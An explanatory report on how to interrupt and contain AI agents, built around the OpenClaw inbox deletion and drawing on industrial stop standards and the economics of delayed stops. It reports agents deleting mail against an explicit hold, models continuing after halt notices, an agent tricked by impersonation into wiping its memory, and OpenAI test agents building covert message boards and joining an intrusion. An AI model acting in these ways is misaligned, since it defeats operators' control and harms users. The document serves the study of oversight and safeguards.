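# Interrupting and containing AI systems: immediate stops, stopping without penalty, and graceful degradation

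## What does it mean to interrupt or contain an AI system?

Interrupting an AI system means pausing it, redirecting it or ending what it is doing. Containing it means letting it keep running with fewer permissions, at a lower speed or within a narrower reach. The question comes up mainly with agents, AI systems that take actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages. An agent's bad action has often taken effect before anyone reads about it, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does nothing until a person uses it. The operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs the agent and has the right to interrupt it, therefore needs a way to step in while the agent is working. Factories, aircraft, chemical plants and stock exchanges have had ways to do this for decades. Agents have them too, though less consistently, and a small accident with one person's email in February 2026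 shows how they can fail.

### The OpenClaw inbox case

OpenClaw is an open-source program that turns a language model into a personal assistant. People install it on their own computer, connect it to their mail, files and other accounts, and instruct it through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) described as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", ran it on a Mac mini desktop computer. She gave the agent access to her real inbox after it had managed a test inbox for weeks without trouble, according to Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*.

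The programmer Willison (2026) copied Yue's account to his weblog, along with a description of her screenshot. She had asked the agent to check the inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". The screenshot begins later, at six in the evening, with the agent deleting mail in bulk. One command, labelled "Nuclear option", was to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. Yue asked what was going on. A minute later she wrote "Do not do that", a minute after that "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW", but the deletions continued. She wrote on X that she could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini.

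Yue finally stopped the agent by ending the programs on that computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) quotes a message in which she later told the agent that she could not get it to stop until she "killed all the processes on the host". The agent apologized and then wrote her rule into a memory file, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

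How much mail she lost is uncertain. Goldman wrote that the agent deleted the entire inbox. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an incident database entry with AI-generated text, gives the figure as "hundreds" of emails. The only command whose scope is visible excluded recent mail and the keep list, which fits the smaller figure better, but there were other commands.

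Yue attributes the lost instruction to the size of her real inbox. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the chat, the emails and the output of every command share that space. OpenClaw's *Compaction* explains in detail how, when a conversation nears the limit, OpenClaw replaces older messages with a summary and keeps recent ones word for word. The full history stays on disk, but the model then works from the summary. By the time the deletions began, the instruction that limited the whole job was in an old message. If the summary left it out, the model still had the task of clearing the inbox but not the condition attached to it.

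This account rests on Yue's word, since there is no public log of the session, but it fits how the software works. It also explains the weeks of successful testing, because a small inbox would rarely have filled the window, so the test never exercised the part that failed. Yue called it a "rookie mistake". OpenClaw's developers have since made the summary include a copy of the active request, though they still warn that older details and pending requests can drop out. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) on OpenClaw, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government regulator, concludes more generally that rules that exist only as text for the model may be bypassed or "forgotten", so where possible the software around the model should require approval for irreversible actions.

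### Why the stop messages did nothing

The model in an agent takes in text and produces text. To delete an email, it has to produce a tool call, which is a request for other software to carry out the deletion. That software is the harness, an ordinary program that runs the model, passes it information and carries out the actions it requests. The harness returns each result to the model, the model produces the next request, and the loop continues until the model produces no more requests or something interrupts it.

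In Yue's case, the harness was OpenClaw, running on the Mac mini. Its tools included a command-line program that could search and trash Gmail messages. To access her account, that program needed a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets the harness use a service. The model probably ran on its maker's servers rather than on the Mac mini, since OpenClaw agents typically rely on an external model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, as IMDA notes.

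So when Yue killed the processes, she ended the harness. The model was most likely unaffected and went on serving other customers. Any further request from it would have been only text, with no program to carry it out. Revoking the credential for the mail account would also have protected the mail, while leaving both the model and the harness running.

A harness can treat a chat message as a command to itself and break the loop, or it can pass the message to the model as more text to read. OpenClaw's harness had stop commands of the first kind, and another user told Yue on X, in a reply that PC Gamer (2026) reprinted, that a plain "stop" would have aborted the run. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that until that week the harness recognised only the command "/stop" and six bare words (stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt), and the word had to be the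 whole message. None of Yue's messages matched, including "STOP OPENCLAW", which had an extra word, so the harness passed them all to the model as conversation.

A setting determines when incoming messages reach the model. According to a copy of the documentation in the openskynet repository, the default in spring 2026 was to collect messages and hold them until the current run ended. With this default, the model would have received "Do not do that" after it had finished with the inbox. Another setting, called steering, delivers messages sooner, but according to OpenClaw's later description, still only after the current batch of tool calls has finished. The model then receives the objection and may or may not change its requests.

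The setting Yue used is not public, so we don't know whether the model received her messages and carried on or never received them. The common description of the case, that the agent ignored her, goes further than the evidence. If the model read her order and carried on, it needs better training. Training would not have helped if the order sat in a queue, and the people who write the harness would instead have to change how it handles messages. A stop that the harness enforces would have worked in both cases.

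PC Gamer's writer reasonably wondered whether the viral episode was real, because he would have tried a bare "stop" first. But the software did have the gap, since anyone can read the six stop words in the old code, and OpenClaw's developers treated it as a defect. Within days they added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything" to the list. The first version of the change included a test to confirm that "do not do that" would not count as a stop, but according to the release notes from OpenClaw (2026), the phrase was later accepted, along with stop words in other languages.

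By October 2026, the list in OpenClaw's *FAQ* included all three of Yue's phrases but no longer included "wait", one of the original six. A longer list catches more people in a panic, but somebody will still type a phrase that isn't on it, such as "no no no cancel that". The same page gives a weaker way to stop background processes, which are programs that the agent has started and left running. To end one, the user should ask the agent to kill it, so the stop again depends on the model acting on the request.

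### The basic terms

An interruption is a human act that pauses, redirects or ends what an AI system is doing. Yue's messages from the phone failed to interrupt the agent, but she succeeded when she killed the processes.

An override is a human decision that replaces the system's own, and the system may keep running. If Yue had pulled one newsletter out of the trash and put its sender on the keep list while the agent kept sorting, she would have overridden its decision.

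A containment mode is a defined state in which the system keeps running with fewer permissions, less speed or narrower reach. With read-only access to the mailbox, for instance, the agent could have kept suggesting deletions but couldn't have carried them out.

A safe state is a condition in which the system can be left without causing further harm. For the inbox, "off" was a safe state because unsorted mail does no harm. "Off" would have been unsafe if the agent had been moving the mail to a new account and was stopped after deleting the originals but before saving the copies.

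Graceful degradation means losing capabilities in planned steps that keep the most important functions going and end in a safe state. For example, Yue's assistant might have first lost the ability to delete messages, then the ability to archive them, while still flagging urgent ones until the end.

### What a usable stop requires

The fullest recent statement by experts comes from the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), published in July after a May meeting in Singapore. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including Yue, and they came from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles. The eighth is interruptibility, which means that human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the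 means of doing so.

The four verbs describe different actions. Pausing Yue's agent would have meant holding the deletions while she looked at what had gone wrong, and redirecting it would have meant restoring her original condition and letting the agent continue under it. She eventually stopped it by killing the processes, but this did not reverse the deletions, which would have meant putting the mail back. The line "Cancellation is not rollback" in OpenClaw's documentation is about the summarising step, but it also applies to email. Messages in a trash folder may be recoverable, but an email that an agent has sent to a stranger is not. Bengio and colleagues accordingly give whoever controls the execution environment, meaning the computers and accounts where the agent acts, the job of halting the agent and, where necessary, undoing its effects.

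The definition describes a goal, and "at any point" makes it a demanding one. According to OpenClaw, an ordinary steering message does not interrupt a tool call that is already under way. The companion report's controls are for agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. The report explicitly leaves aside agents that work exactly as built and effectively pursue the wrong goal.

In practice, a way to interrupt or contain an AI system should take effect at once, carry little penalty for the people using it, work without the system's agreement, come in graded forms, and leave the people who depend on the system with something that works.

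The obvious problem in the inbox was speed. The agent was working through the mail in batches, in a loop, and it kept deleting messages while Yue typed. She spent the first minute asking what it was doing before she told it to stop. Most people would do the same, because stopping an agent that is doing its job properly throws work away.

A mistaken stop does far more harm to a company than to one person with a mailbox. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a *Scientific American* article from September 2026, that cutting off a system locally is technically trivial, since it can be as simple as unplugging a cable. The harder problem, in his view, is that a shutdown disrupts operations and puts the company at a competitive disadvantage, so the people who control the switch have reasons not to use it.

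The firmest requirement in the official guidance is that a stop must work without the system's agreement. Bengio and colleagues want shutdown and override to operate outside the agent's reasoning loop, as privileges of the surrounding system. IMDA wants kill switches on a separate control plane, a layer of infrastructure that the agent cannot reach or change, and does not consider an agent contained if it can disable its own kill switch. The EU's rule on a "stop" button for high-risk AI systems supports the same requirement. Nothing suggests that the agent resisted Yue, but the only stop she could find from her phone did not meet this requirement. It ran through the model, so it could work only if the message arrived in time and the model then acted on it.

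She also knew of only two options that evening. She could send a chat message, which did nothing, or kill every process on the machine. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that a kill switch is better understood as "an ecosystem of actions" that can stop, isolate and safely degrade a system. Bengio and colleagues likewise ask developers for options ranging from slowing an agent down to ending it. Operators whose only option is drastic will tend to wait until they are certain something is wrong, and by then much of the mail may be gone. A milder option lets them act on a mild suspicion.

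The inbox case is least informative about the fifth requirement, because only Yue relied on the agent. Once it was stopped, she could sort her own mail, as she had before installing it. A company whose agent answers its customers may no longer have the staff to take over when someone switches the agent off, and the person deciding whether to stop it will know that.

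## What has to happen for a stop to take effect at once?

Several things have to happen between an agent's first harmful action and the last one that still takes effect. Someone has to notice that something is wrong and decide to stop the agent. That person then has to reach a control that works, the signal has to travel from the control to the software that carries out the actions, and any action already under way has to finish or break off. The whole interval is the stop latency. If the agent does damage at a steady rate, then

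harm = rate × (noticing + deciding + reaching + travelling + finishing)

In this invented example, an agent is wrongly deleting three emails a second. Its owner notices after ten seconds and takes five more to decide to stop it. The only control that works is on a computer a minute away. The table compares this with a stop button the owner can reach within a second.

| | Control a minute away | Control within reach |
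|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 10 s | 10 s |
| Deciding | 5 s | 5 s |
| Reaching the control | 60 s | 1 s |
| Signal travelling | 2 s | 2 s |
| Actions under way finishing | 1 s | 1 s |
| Stop latency | 78 s | 19 s |
| Emails lost | 234 | 57 |

The nearby button saves 177 emails, even though the owner notices and decides no faster. Making the stop signal instantaneous would have saved six. With the button nearby, noticing takes more than half of the remaining time, so the alert would be the next thing to improve. Slowing the agent to one deletion a second would also help, limiting the loss to 78 emails for the owner with the distant computer.

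The formula assumes that harm arrives in small, equal pieces, but often it doesn't. The agent in the OpenClaw case deleted mail in batches, and a single command that trashes a thousand messages does all its damage at once. If the harm is one payment to the wrong account, any stop after the payment is too late, and only a check beforehand would help. Fast stops matter most for agents that take many small actions in a row.

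For some systems, even a nearby button is too slow. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) tested ways of containing faults on a small smart-home system, in which an assistant answered requests and switched a desk lamp on a schedule. They planted an error in the schedule and raised an alert 15 seconds after the assistant began serving users. By then, seven wrong lamp commands had typically gone through and 13 more were on the way, the earliest due 7.6 seconds later. In their main test runs, a control signal to the busiest computer sometimes took 2.3 seconds to take effect. With that delay, stopping the next command leaves about five seconds to decide and reach the control. Software can act in that time, but a person who first wants to understand what is happening probably can't.

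### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, order-routing software at Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, made unintended share trades for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US stock-market regulator, the SEC. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

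Knight was adding a feature to the software, called SMARS, and a technician failed to copy the new code to one of its eight servers. That server still held an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used to count the shares it had traded and stop when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting elsewhere in the program and did not retest Power Peg. When 212 small customer orders arrived with the setting that now activated the new feature, the eighth server ran Power Peg instead and kept sending orders to the market long after each customer's order was full. This produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second.

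Staff could have noticed the problem before the market opened. Between 8:01 a.m. and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. That account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell which source the trades came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen didn't display limits. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy.

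The technology team then tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading. Knight had no procedure for halting the software when it malfunctioned, and in the SEC's view its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still held Power Peg, so more incoming orders activated it and the problem got worse.

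The eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. Knight had an automatic cut-off for some strategies of one trading group, which stopped their trading when losses passed a limit. A similar limit on SMARS would have stopped its trading without anyone having to notice the problem and decide to act. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight paid $12 million to settle the agency's first enforcement action under the rule that requires such controls.

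### The emergency stop on a machine

Factories have standard rules for keeping these intervals short. ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), covers the emergency stop, usually a red button on or near the machine. A single human action must trigger the stop. It must work at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, but it must not interfere with protective functions such as freeing a trapped person. Once triggered, the stop stays in force until someone resets it by hand, and the reset must not start the machine.

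ISO also requires designers to build the function so that the person deciding whether to press the button doesn't have to consider the consequences. The designer has to consider them beforehand and choose a way of stopping that creates no additional hazards and needs no further intervention. The person at the machine then only has to judge whether there is an emergency. An operator who has to wonder whether killing an agent will corrupt the customer database will take longer to decide.

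By default, the emergency stop button covers the whole machine. A button may cover a smaller zone where stopping all the linked machinery could create hazards or needlessly disrupt production, as long as people can tell which zone each button covers. ISO treats the emergency stop as an addition to other safeguards, never a substitute for them. By the same reasoning, an agent whose job is only to sort mail should not have permission to delete it, even if it has a good stop button.

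Another standard, IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, covers how the machine comes to rest. It defines three stop categories, which Schneider Electric and Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describe in similar terms. A category 0 stop cuts power to the moving parts immediately, so they come to rest in an uncontrolled way. A category 1 stop uses the machine's power to bring it to a controlled halt, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterwards.

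An agent's model produces only text, so the nearest thing to a motor is the harness's access to accounts and computers. A category 0 stop would therefore revoke the agent's credentials and kill the harness, together with every program it has started. A category 1 stop would start no new tool calls, let the current one reach a safe point, and record what had happened before revoking the credentials and killing the harness and its programs. Category 2 corresponds to a pause. The harness starts nothing new but keeps running, with the conversation in memory and the credentials still valid, so the work can resume quickly.

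wenglor's *Stop Category*, a manufacturer's glossary entry, rules out category 2 for stops in the event of danger, and ISO likewise has designers choose between 0 and 1 for the emergency stop. That restriction makes sense for agents too. A pause suits an operator who has seen something odd and wants a closer look. If an outsider may have taken over the agent, or the harness itself is faulty, a pause leaves the credentials valid and relies on the software that is under suspicion.

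### When an abrupt stop does the damage

Cutting the power isn't the safest way to stop many machines. Leuze notes that an unbraked vertical axis can drop under its own weight after someone has safely shut off the compressed air. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that escalators have a gentler stop for ordinary use. Washington's "glide stop" brought the steps to rest over up to 60 inches (about 1.5 metres), because an immediate halt can injure the people standing on them.

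In a chemical plant the danger is much greater. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reacting material under control. If an operator cuts the power or closes a valve without considering the state of the process, the reaction may run out of control or the plant may release toxic gas. Engineers therefore design a fixed order for shutting the plant down, which Perez calls a sequenced shutdown. Qualified operators follow written procedures, and an automatic system of sensors, logic and valves backs them up by bringing the plant to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. Relief valves and physical containment cover what the automatic system misses.

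Engineers commonly design automatic systems so that a loss of power moves the process towards safety. Some processes have no such safeguard, or have one that fails along with everything else. The Arkema plant in Crosby, Texas, made organic peroxides, chemicals that had to be kept cold. *Arkema Inc. Chemical Plant Fire*, a summary by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), reports that flooding from Hurricane Harvey disabled the plant's refrigeration on 29 August 2017. Workers had moved the peroxides into refrigerated trailers, but three of the trailers could not be moved to higher ground and failed when they flooded. On 31 August the chemicals caught fire by themselves. More than 200 neighbours had to leave their homes, and 21 people sought medical attention after reported exposure to the fumes, the CSB found. Nobody at Arkema had pressed a stop button, but one that cut the power to those trailers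 would have had the same effect as the flood, because for some equipment "off" is the dangerous state.

An agent that pays supplier invoices can get into a similar position if it sends each payment and then marks the invoice as paid. If the operator kills it between the two steps, the money has gone but the invoice still looks unpaid, and the next run may pay it again. A controlled stop would let the agent mark that invoice before ending. The stop also needs a time limit, after which the software cuts access anyway, because a stuck tool call could otherwise delay it indefinitely. For an agent that only reads and sorts, an immediate kill does no harm and is simpler. ISO leaves the choice of category to a risk assessment done before the machine runs. Operators of agents also have reason to choose in advance, because they will not be able to analyse payment steps during an emergency.

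### Where a stop can act in an agent's loop

A stop can act at several points in the loop between the model and the harness, and stopping at some of them prevents much more harm than stopping at others.

While the model is generating text, the harness can close the connection and discard the unfinished reply. This saves money but usually prevents little harm, because text does nothing until the harness acts on it. However, some harnesses start simple read-only tool calls before the reply is complete, and a badly written harness may run a half-finished call from a reply it has cut off. Joshi (2026) describes both cases in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, after building a desktop harness called Crewroom and examining ten others.

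In Slack, the workplace chat service, a stop button appears while an agent is working. Slack's *agent_session_stopped event* describes what happens when a user clicks it. Slack halts any message the agent is still writing to the screen and notifies the agent's software, which then has to stop any other work, clean up, confirm to the user that the work has stopped, and change the displayed status. If the developer forgets part of this, the text the user sees may stop while a database query or a purchase continues. If the developer hasn't signed up for the notification, the user sees a loading indicator that does nothing when clicked.

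The most useful time to check for a stop is just before a tool call, when the harness can still prevent the whole action. Some harnesses check only once per round of the loop, so if a reply contains several tool calls, some of them can still run after a stop arrives. Joshi's rule is to check before every tool start and before every new request to the model. The harness also has to withdraw any open request for approval. Otherwise someone may click "Allow" on a request left on the screen, and the harness will carry out a step of a job that a person has already stopped.

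A command that is already running is harder to stop. Joshi started a 30-second command in Crewroom and pressed Ctrl-C, the usual keyboard shortcut for interrupting a program. In all three attempts, the harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command ran to its end and had its full effect. The remedy is to end the entire group of programs that the command has started, which loses partial work.

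A user of Google's coding tool Antigravity, Ihza_Fikri_Zaki_Karu, reported in *Unable to cancel/interrupt ongoing agent execution* that the tool had no working way to interrupt a command. Antigravity held back a typed request to stop and showed the notice "Executor has not processed the previous input yet". Someone replied on Google's developer forum, recommending closing the application or waiting for the default 30-second timeout. This is one person's report, and other users may have had a button that worked. But an agent deleting three emails a second would delete 90 in those 30 seconds, after the user had already noticed the problem and typed the request to stop.

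Developers who build agents from ready-made frameworks get whatever stop the framework provides. Zhan and colleagues compared seven frameworks and protocols using their documentation and released code. CrewAI had no stop command, only limits on time and on the number of rounds. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a cancellation stops some tools when they next pause to wait for something, but does not stop tools written to run without pausing. LangGraph stops the program handling the run, but a tool call may already have started. Under MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools, the side receiving a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". Developers can add a more reliable stop of their own, and probably should if they use one of these frameworks for consequential actions.

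Many agents hand parts of their work to other agents, often called sub-agents, and a stop has to reach those too. A2A, a protocol that lets agents work together, has a command to cancel one task but none to cancel them all, so the operator has to list the tasks on each server and cancel them one by one. An operator can also easily stop the wrong agent. In the smart-home test, blocking the faulty schedule at its source after the late alert prevented none of the 13 remaining wrong lamp commands, because the assistant had already read the schedule. Blocking all device commands prevented all 13 but also cut off an unrelated agent that was working correctly.

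Zhan and colleagues' own method keeps a record of which agent has read what, and uses it to stop only the actions that the bad data could have reached. It stopped all 13 lamp commands and left the unrelated agent running. But the record has to be up to date, and with 63 agents the central record fell behind by tens of seconds. Only one of 22 runs was free of further wrong actions after the alert. The delay came from working out where to send the stop signals, which themselves took well under a tenth of a second in a typical run.

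Finally, some work no longer needs the agent. The agent may have scheduled a job for three in the morning or sent an instruction to a supplier. Killing the harness affects neither, and Perez points out that a clean stop has to close each of them in turn. The operator can cancel the scheduled job if the harness has kept a list of such jobs somewhere that survives the stop. The message to the supplier has already gone, so the operator can only send another. Saving and undoing work helps make stops less disruptive, but the list has to exist before the stop.

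### A channel outside the model's reasoning

Telling an agent in words to stop sometimes works. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measured how often. An agent had to check the health of a server, which took several harmless commands. After the first or second command, it received a notice to halt, either as a message in the conversation or as extra lines in a command's output. With two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, none of 40 runs stopped. The agents ran about two and a half more commands on average, which completed the job. Their final reports always acknowledged the notice when it was in the conversation, but never mentioned it when it was in the command output.

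Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs on the same test. In a separate experiment with six models, the models stopped on their own in 23% of runs. Software in the harness that ended the loop as soon as the notice appeared worked all 120 times.

The models tested are old, and newer ones may well do better. The task was also harmless, so finishing it did no damage. The harness's perfect score shows only that a program instructed to end the loop did so. Still, the models' scores ranged from 0% to 80%, which is a good reason not to depend on the model to stop. An operator who replaces one model with another could make stopping much less reliable without changing the harness.

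It would not clearly be better if models obeyed every such notice. Text in a command's output can come from anyone who can write to that server, and a well-trained model has reason to be wary of instructions it finds there. A separate channel avoids this problem because the harness can act on the operator's signal without the model having to judge whether it is genuine. The server's owner also has a separate channel, even without any control over the agent, and can close the account or block the connection. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, stopped an intrusion by OpenAI's agents this way without knowing where the agents came from.

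The separate channel also needs protection. In 2017 investigators found malicious software in a Saudi petrochemical plant that was built to reprogram the safety controllers, the devices meant to bring the plant to a safe state. Perez writes that they discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Joshi describes a more ordinary weakness in harnesses, a settings page that accepts the agent's own credential. If the stop is one of those settings, the agent can switch it off, perhaps while just tidying up a configuration file.

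### Who is asking for the stop?

If a stop works instantly for anyone who asks, strangers can use it too. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes a test of this on Ash, an agent on the chat platform Discord. A researcher who was not Ash's owner changed their display name to the owner's, "Chris". In their existing channel, Ash noticed that the account's permanent user ID had not changed, and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record of the earlier conversation there and accepted the researcher as its owner. It complied with a request to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and reassigned administrative access.

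Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's standing instructions. That would help on Discord, but it still relies on the model, which is the part that failed, to check the ID. The harness receives the sender's ID with every message and can compare it with a list in any channel, including a new one.

The case also shows why it helps to separate the power to stop an agent from other powers. If a stranger shuts the agent down, that is a nuisance, but the owner can restart it. The lasting damage came from the deletion of the agent's memory and the change of administrator, which the stranger obtained with the same false identity. If the stop command can only stop the agent, an operator can be fairly generous about who may use it.

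Requiring a password before someone can stop an AI system delays the stop in an emergency. A stop button on a factory floor hardly needs a password, since only a person standing near the machine can press it, but physical distance doesn't restrict who can reach an agent over the internet. The obvious solution is to check identity beforehand, so that an operator who has already logged in on a phone can stop the agent with one tap.

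Strict checks can prevent someone from stopping an agent in an emergency. Perez imagines a kitchen fire in which an agent has let an oven overheat and the only person at home is a child with no account. An agent that controls something physical should therefore also have a stop switch that anyone in the room can use.

### Confirmation and restart

Someone who presses stop needs to know whether it worked, and a "stop received" message doesn't confirm that. The false "aborted before completion" message in Joshi's harness was worse than no message, because an operator who believed it would not have checked any further. A false message can also mislead the model. If a payment went through but is recorded as aborted, an agent that later resumes the job may well send it again.

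A useful confirmation would show the operator that the harness will start nothing new, whether anything is still running, and which actions have an unknown outcome. Zhan and colleagues designed their system to report unknown outcomes. When the records fell behind in the test with 63 agents, the system marked the state as indeterminate, and it did not wrongly report that it had contained the fault in any of the 22 runs. They also scored all their tests from logs kept at the receiving end, such as the device that a command would have switched, rather than from the agents' own records. An operator can likewise check the mailbox to see whether messages are still disappearing.

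The stop then has to last. Many programs restart automatically after a crash, and a harness that someone has killed looks much like one that has crashed unless the stop leaves a mark that the restarting program checks. Joshi describes the reverse fault, in which a leftover crash marker survives a deliberate stop and the restarted harness continues the work that the person had ended. ISO's rule for machines would prevent this, because it requires a person to reset the stop deliberately and a separate command to start the machine.

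The instructions for a machine also have to include an inspection before the reset. Before the intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI's test agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had turned a shared software repository into a message board. Monitoring flagged the activity, but its significance wasn't clear and the run continued. Zhan and colleagues recount that OpenAI later halted the experiments and wiped the repository. The halt ended the runs, but new agents could still find a way to communicate, and within two days they had built another board. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 then joined the attack.

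## Why do people wait too long before stopping a system?

Good engineering can shorten most of the delay in stopping a system, but usually a person still has to decide to stop it, and people often decide late. One reason is that stopping can cause losses. If a mistaken stop would cause large ones, it makes sense to wait for better evidence, though any harm the system is doing continues in the meantime. People also leave machines running when they would lose almost nothing by stopping them, because they haven't noticed the danger, have misjudged it, or don't know that they are allowed to step in. Reducing the losses from a stop doesn't shorten these other delays.

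### When stopping pays

Suppose an operator suspects that an agent is malfunctioning but isn't sure. Let p be the probability that something is wrong, and H the harm that a stop would avoid if it is. Let C be the cost of a false stop, which is an interruption of a system that was doing nothing wrong. Stopping avoids pH of harm on average, and it wastes (1 − p)C on average, because 1 − p is the probability that the agent was fine. So stopping pays when

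pH > (1 − p)C

Collecting the terms with p gives p(C + H) > C, and the threshold is

p* = C / (C + H)

Suppose a malfunction would do $100,000 of harm and a false stop costs $1,000, perhaps an hour of lost work. Stopping is then worthwhile once the probability of a malfunction exceeds 1,000/101,000, or about 1%. At that threshold, about 99 stops in 100 will prove unnecessary and the operator will look overcautious, but stopping is still the right policy. If the potential harm is the same but a false stop costs $50,000, because the agent handles a shop's orders and takes a day to restart, the threshold rises to 50,000/150,000, or 33%.

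### How a higher threshold becomes a delay

Suspicion usually builds from small signs, such as an odd log entry or a customer's complaint. Suppose the operator starts with odds of 1 to 999 that the agent is malfunctioning, a probability of 0.1%. If each sign is twice as likely to appear when the agent is malfunctioning as when it is fine, each one doubles the odds.

| Warning signs so far | Odds that something is wrong | Probability | Worth stopping? |
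|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% | No |
| 3 | 8 to 999 | 0.8% | No |
| 4 | 16 to 999 | 1.6% | Yes, if a false stop costs $1,000 |
| 8 | 256 to 999 | 20% | Only at $1,000 |
| 9 | 512 to 999 | 34% | Yes, even at $50,000 |

A person stops the system after four signs of trouble when the penalty for stopping is small, but waits for nine when it is large. If a sign arrives every minute, the larger penalty delays the stop by five minutes, during which an agent deleting three emails a second would delete another 900.

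Each doubling of C adds roughly one sign to the number needed before stopping. Reducing the loss from a false stop by a tenth will therefore rarely change that number, and large reductions matter most. The loss also matters more when the evidence is weak. If each sign raised the odds by only a fifth, the stop with the smaller loss would come after 13 signs and the one with the larger loss after 35. These counts assume that the signs are independent. Ten error messages with the same underlying cause provide little more evidence than one.

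The formula compares only stopping now and leaving the agent alone, but an operator can also wait for one more sign before deciding. Waiting may be better when signs come quickly and harm comes slowly, so even a careful operator may wait somewhat beyond p*.

### Who pays, and how much is left to save

The person who can stop a system usually bears a larger share of the loss from an unnecessary stop than of the harm from a late one. An employee who halts an agent that was working properly has to explain the lost work to a manager the same day. If the employee lets a harmful agent keep running, much of the harm falls on customers or on the company as a whole.

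Suppose the employee feels the whole $1,000 cost of a false stop but only 1% of the $100,000 harm. The employee's threshold is then 1,000/(1,000 + 1,000), or 50%, although everyone together would be better off with a stop at 1%. The employee therefore stops the system after ten signs instead of four. With the $50,000 stop, the employee's threshold is 98%, reached after sixteen signs. Telling employees to be more careful won't help much when waiting is the sensible choice for them. The company has to change what a false stop costs them personally, which is the purpose of no-blame policies. Conversely, someone who will take the blame for any accident and pays nothing for downtime will stop the system too readily.

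H also falls as a malfunction continues, because a stop can only prevent harm that hasn't happened yet. Suppose a malfunction does $10,000 of harm a minute for ten minutes, and one warning sign arrives at the end of each minute. With the $1,000 stop, the operator acts after the fifth sign and prevents $50,000 of harm. With the $50,000 stop, the operator never acts. After nine signs, the odds of a malfunction are about one to two, but only $10,000 of harm can still be prevented, so stopping would be worthwhile only at odds better than five to one. All $100,000 of harm occurs even though the operator calculated correctly every minute.

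When harm spreads, as when leaked passwords let an intruder into one account after another, the harm that stopping could still prevent may grow while the operator waits. As it grows, the threshold for stopping falls.

### Pilots who land anyway

Airlines have a written rule for when pilots must break off a landing, so aviation has unusually good data on stops that people should have made and didn't. The aircraft has to be stable by a set height, typically 1,000 feet above the ground in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. Stable means that it is on the right path at the right speed, descending at a moderate rate, with its wheels and flaps in position. If it isn't stable, most airlines require a go-around, in which the pilots add power, climb away and try again.

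Pilots rarely abandon a landing when company policy requires it. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report for the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, estimated that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and found that only about 3% of those end in the required go-around, in which the crew breaks off the landing. Out of 10,000 approaches, up to 400 are unstable, and the crew goes around in about 12 of those and lands in the rest.

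An earlier Foundation task force studied 76 accidents and serious incidents during approach and landing. The crew had begun a go-around in only 17% of them. In 42%, the task force found what pilots call "press-on-itis", continuing an approach when conditions suggest they shouldn't. Blajev and Curtis estimate that deciding to go around could prevent about half of all aviation accidents, though they call the underlying studies somewhat subjective.

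To find out why crews continue unstable approaches, the project surveyed 2,340 pilots about a recent one. Many had experienced both outcomes in the past five years, going around from one unstable approach and landing from another. The researchers randomly assigned these pilots to describe either their last go-around or their last unstable landing, so that differences between the answers would not just reflect differences between the pilots.

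| Pilots' answers | Describing a go-around | Describing an unstable landing |
|---|---|---|
| The instability was risky or unmanageable (out of 6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| The company would support a go-around (out of 6) | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| Company pressure to land affected the decision (out of 4) | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| Commercial pressure, such as passengers' connections (out of 4) | 1.43 | 1.60 |
| Pressure from peers or the profession (out of 4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
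| Reluctance to take on the demands of a go-around (out of 4) | 1.44 | 1.63 |
| The company reprimands pilots for go-arounds | 7% | 4% |
| The company reprimands pilots for unstable landings | 50% | 45% |

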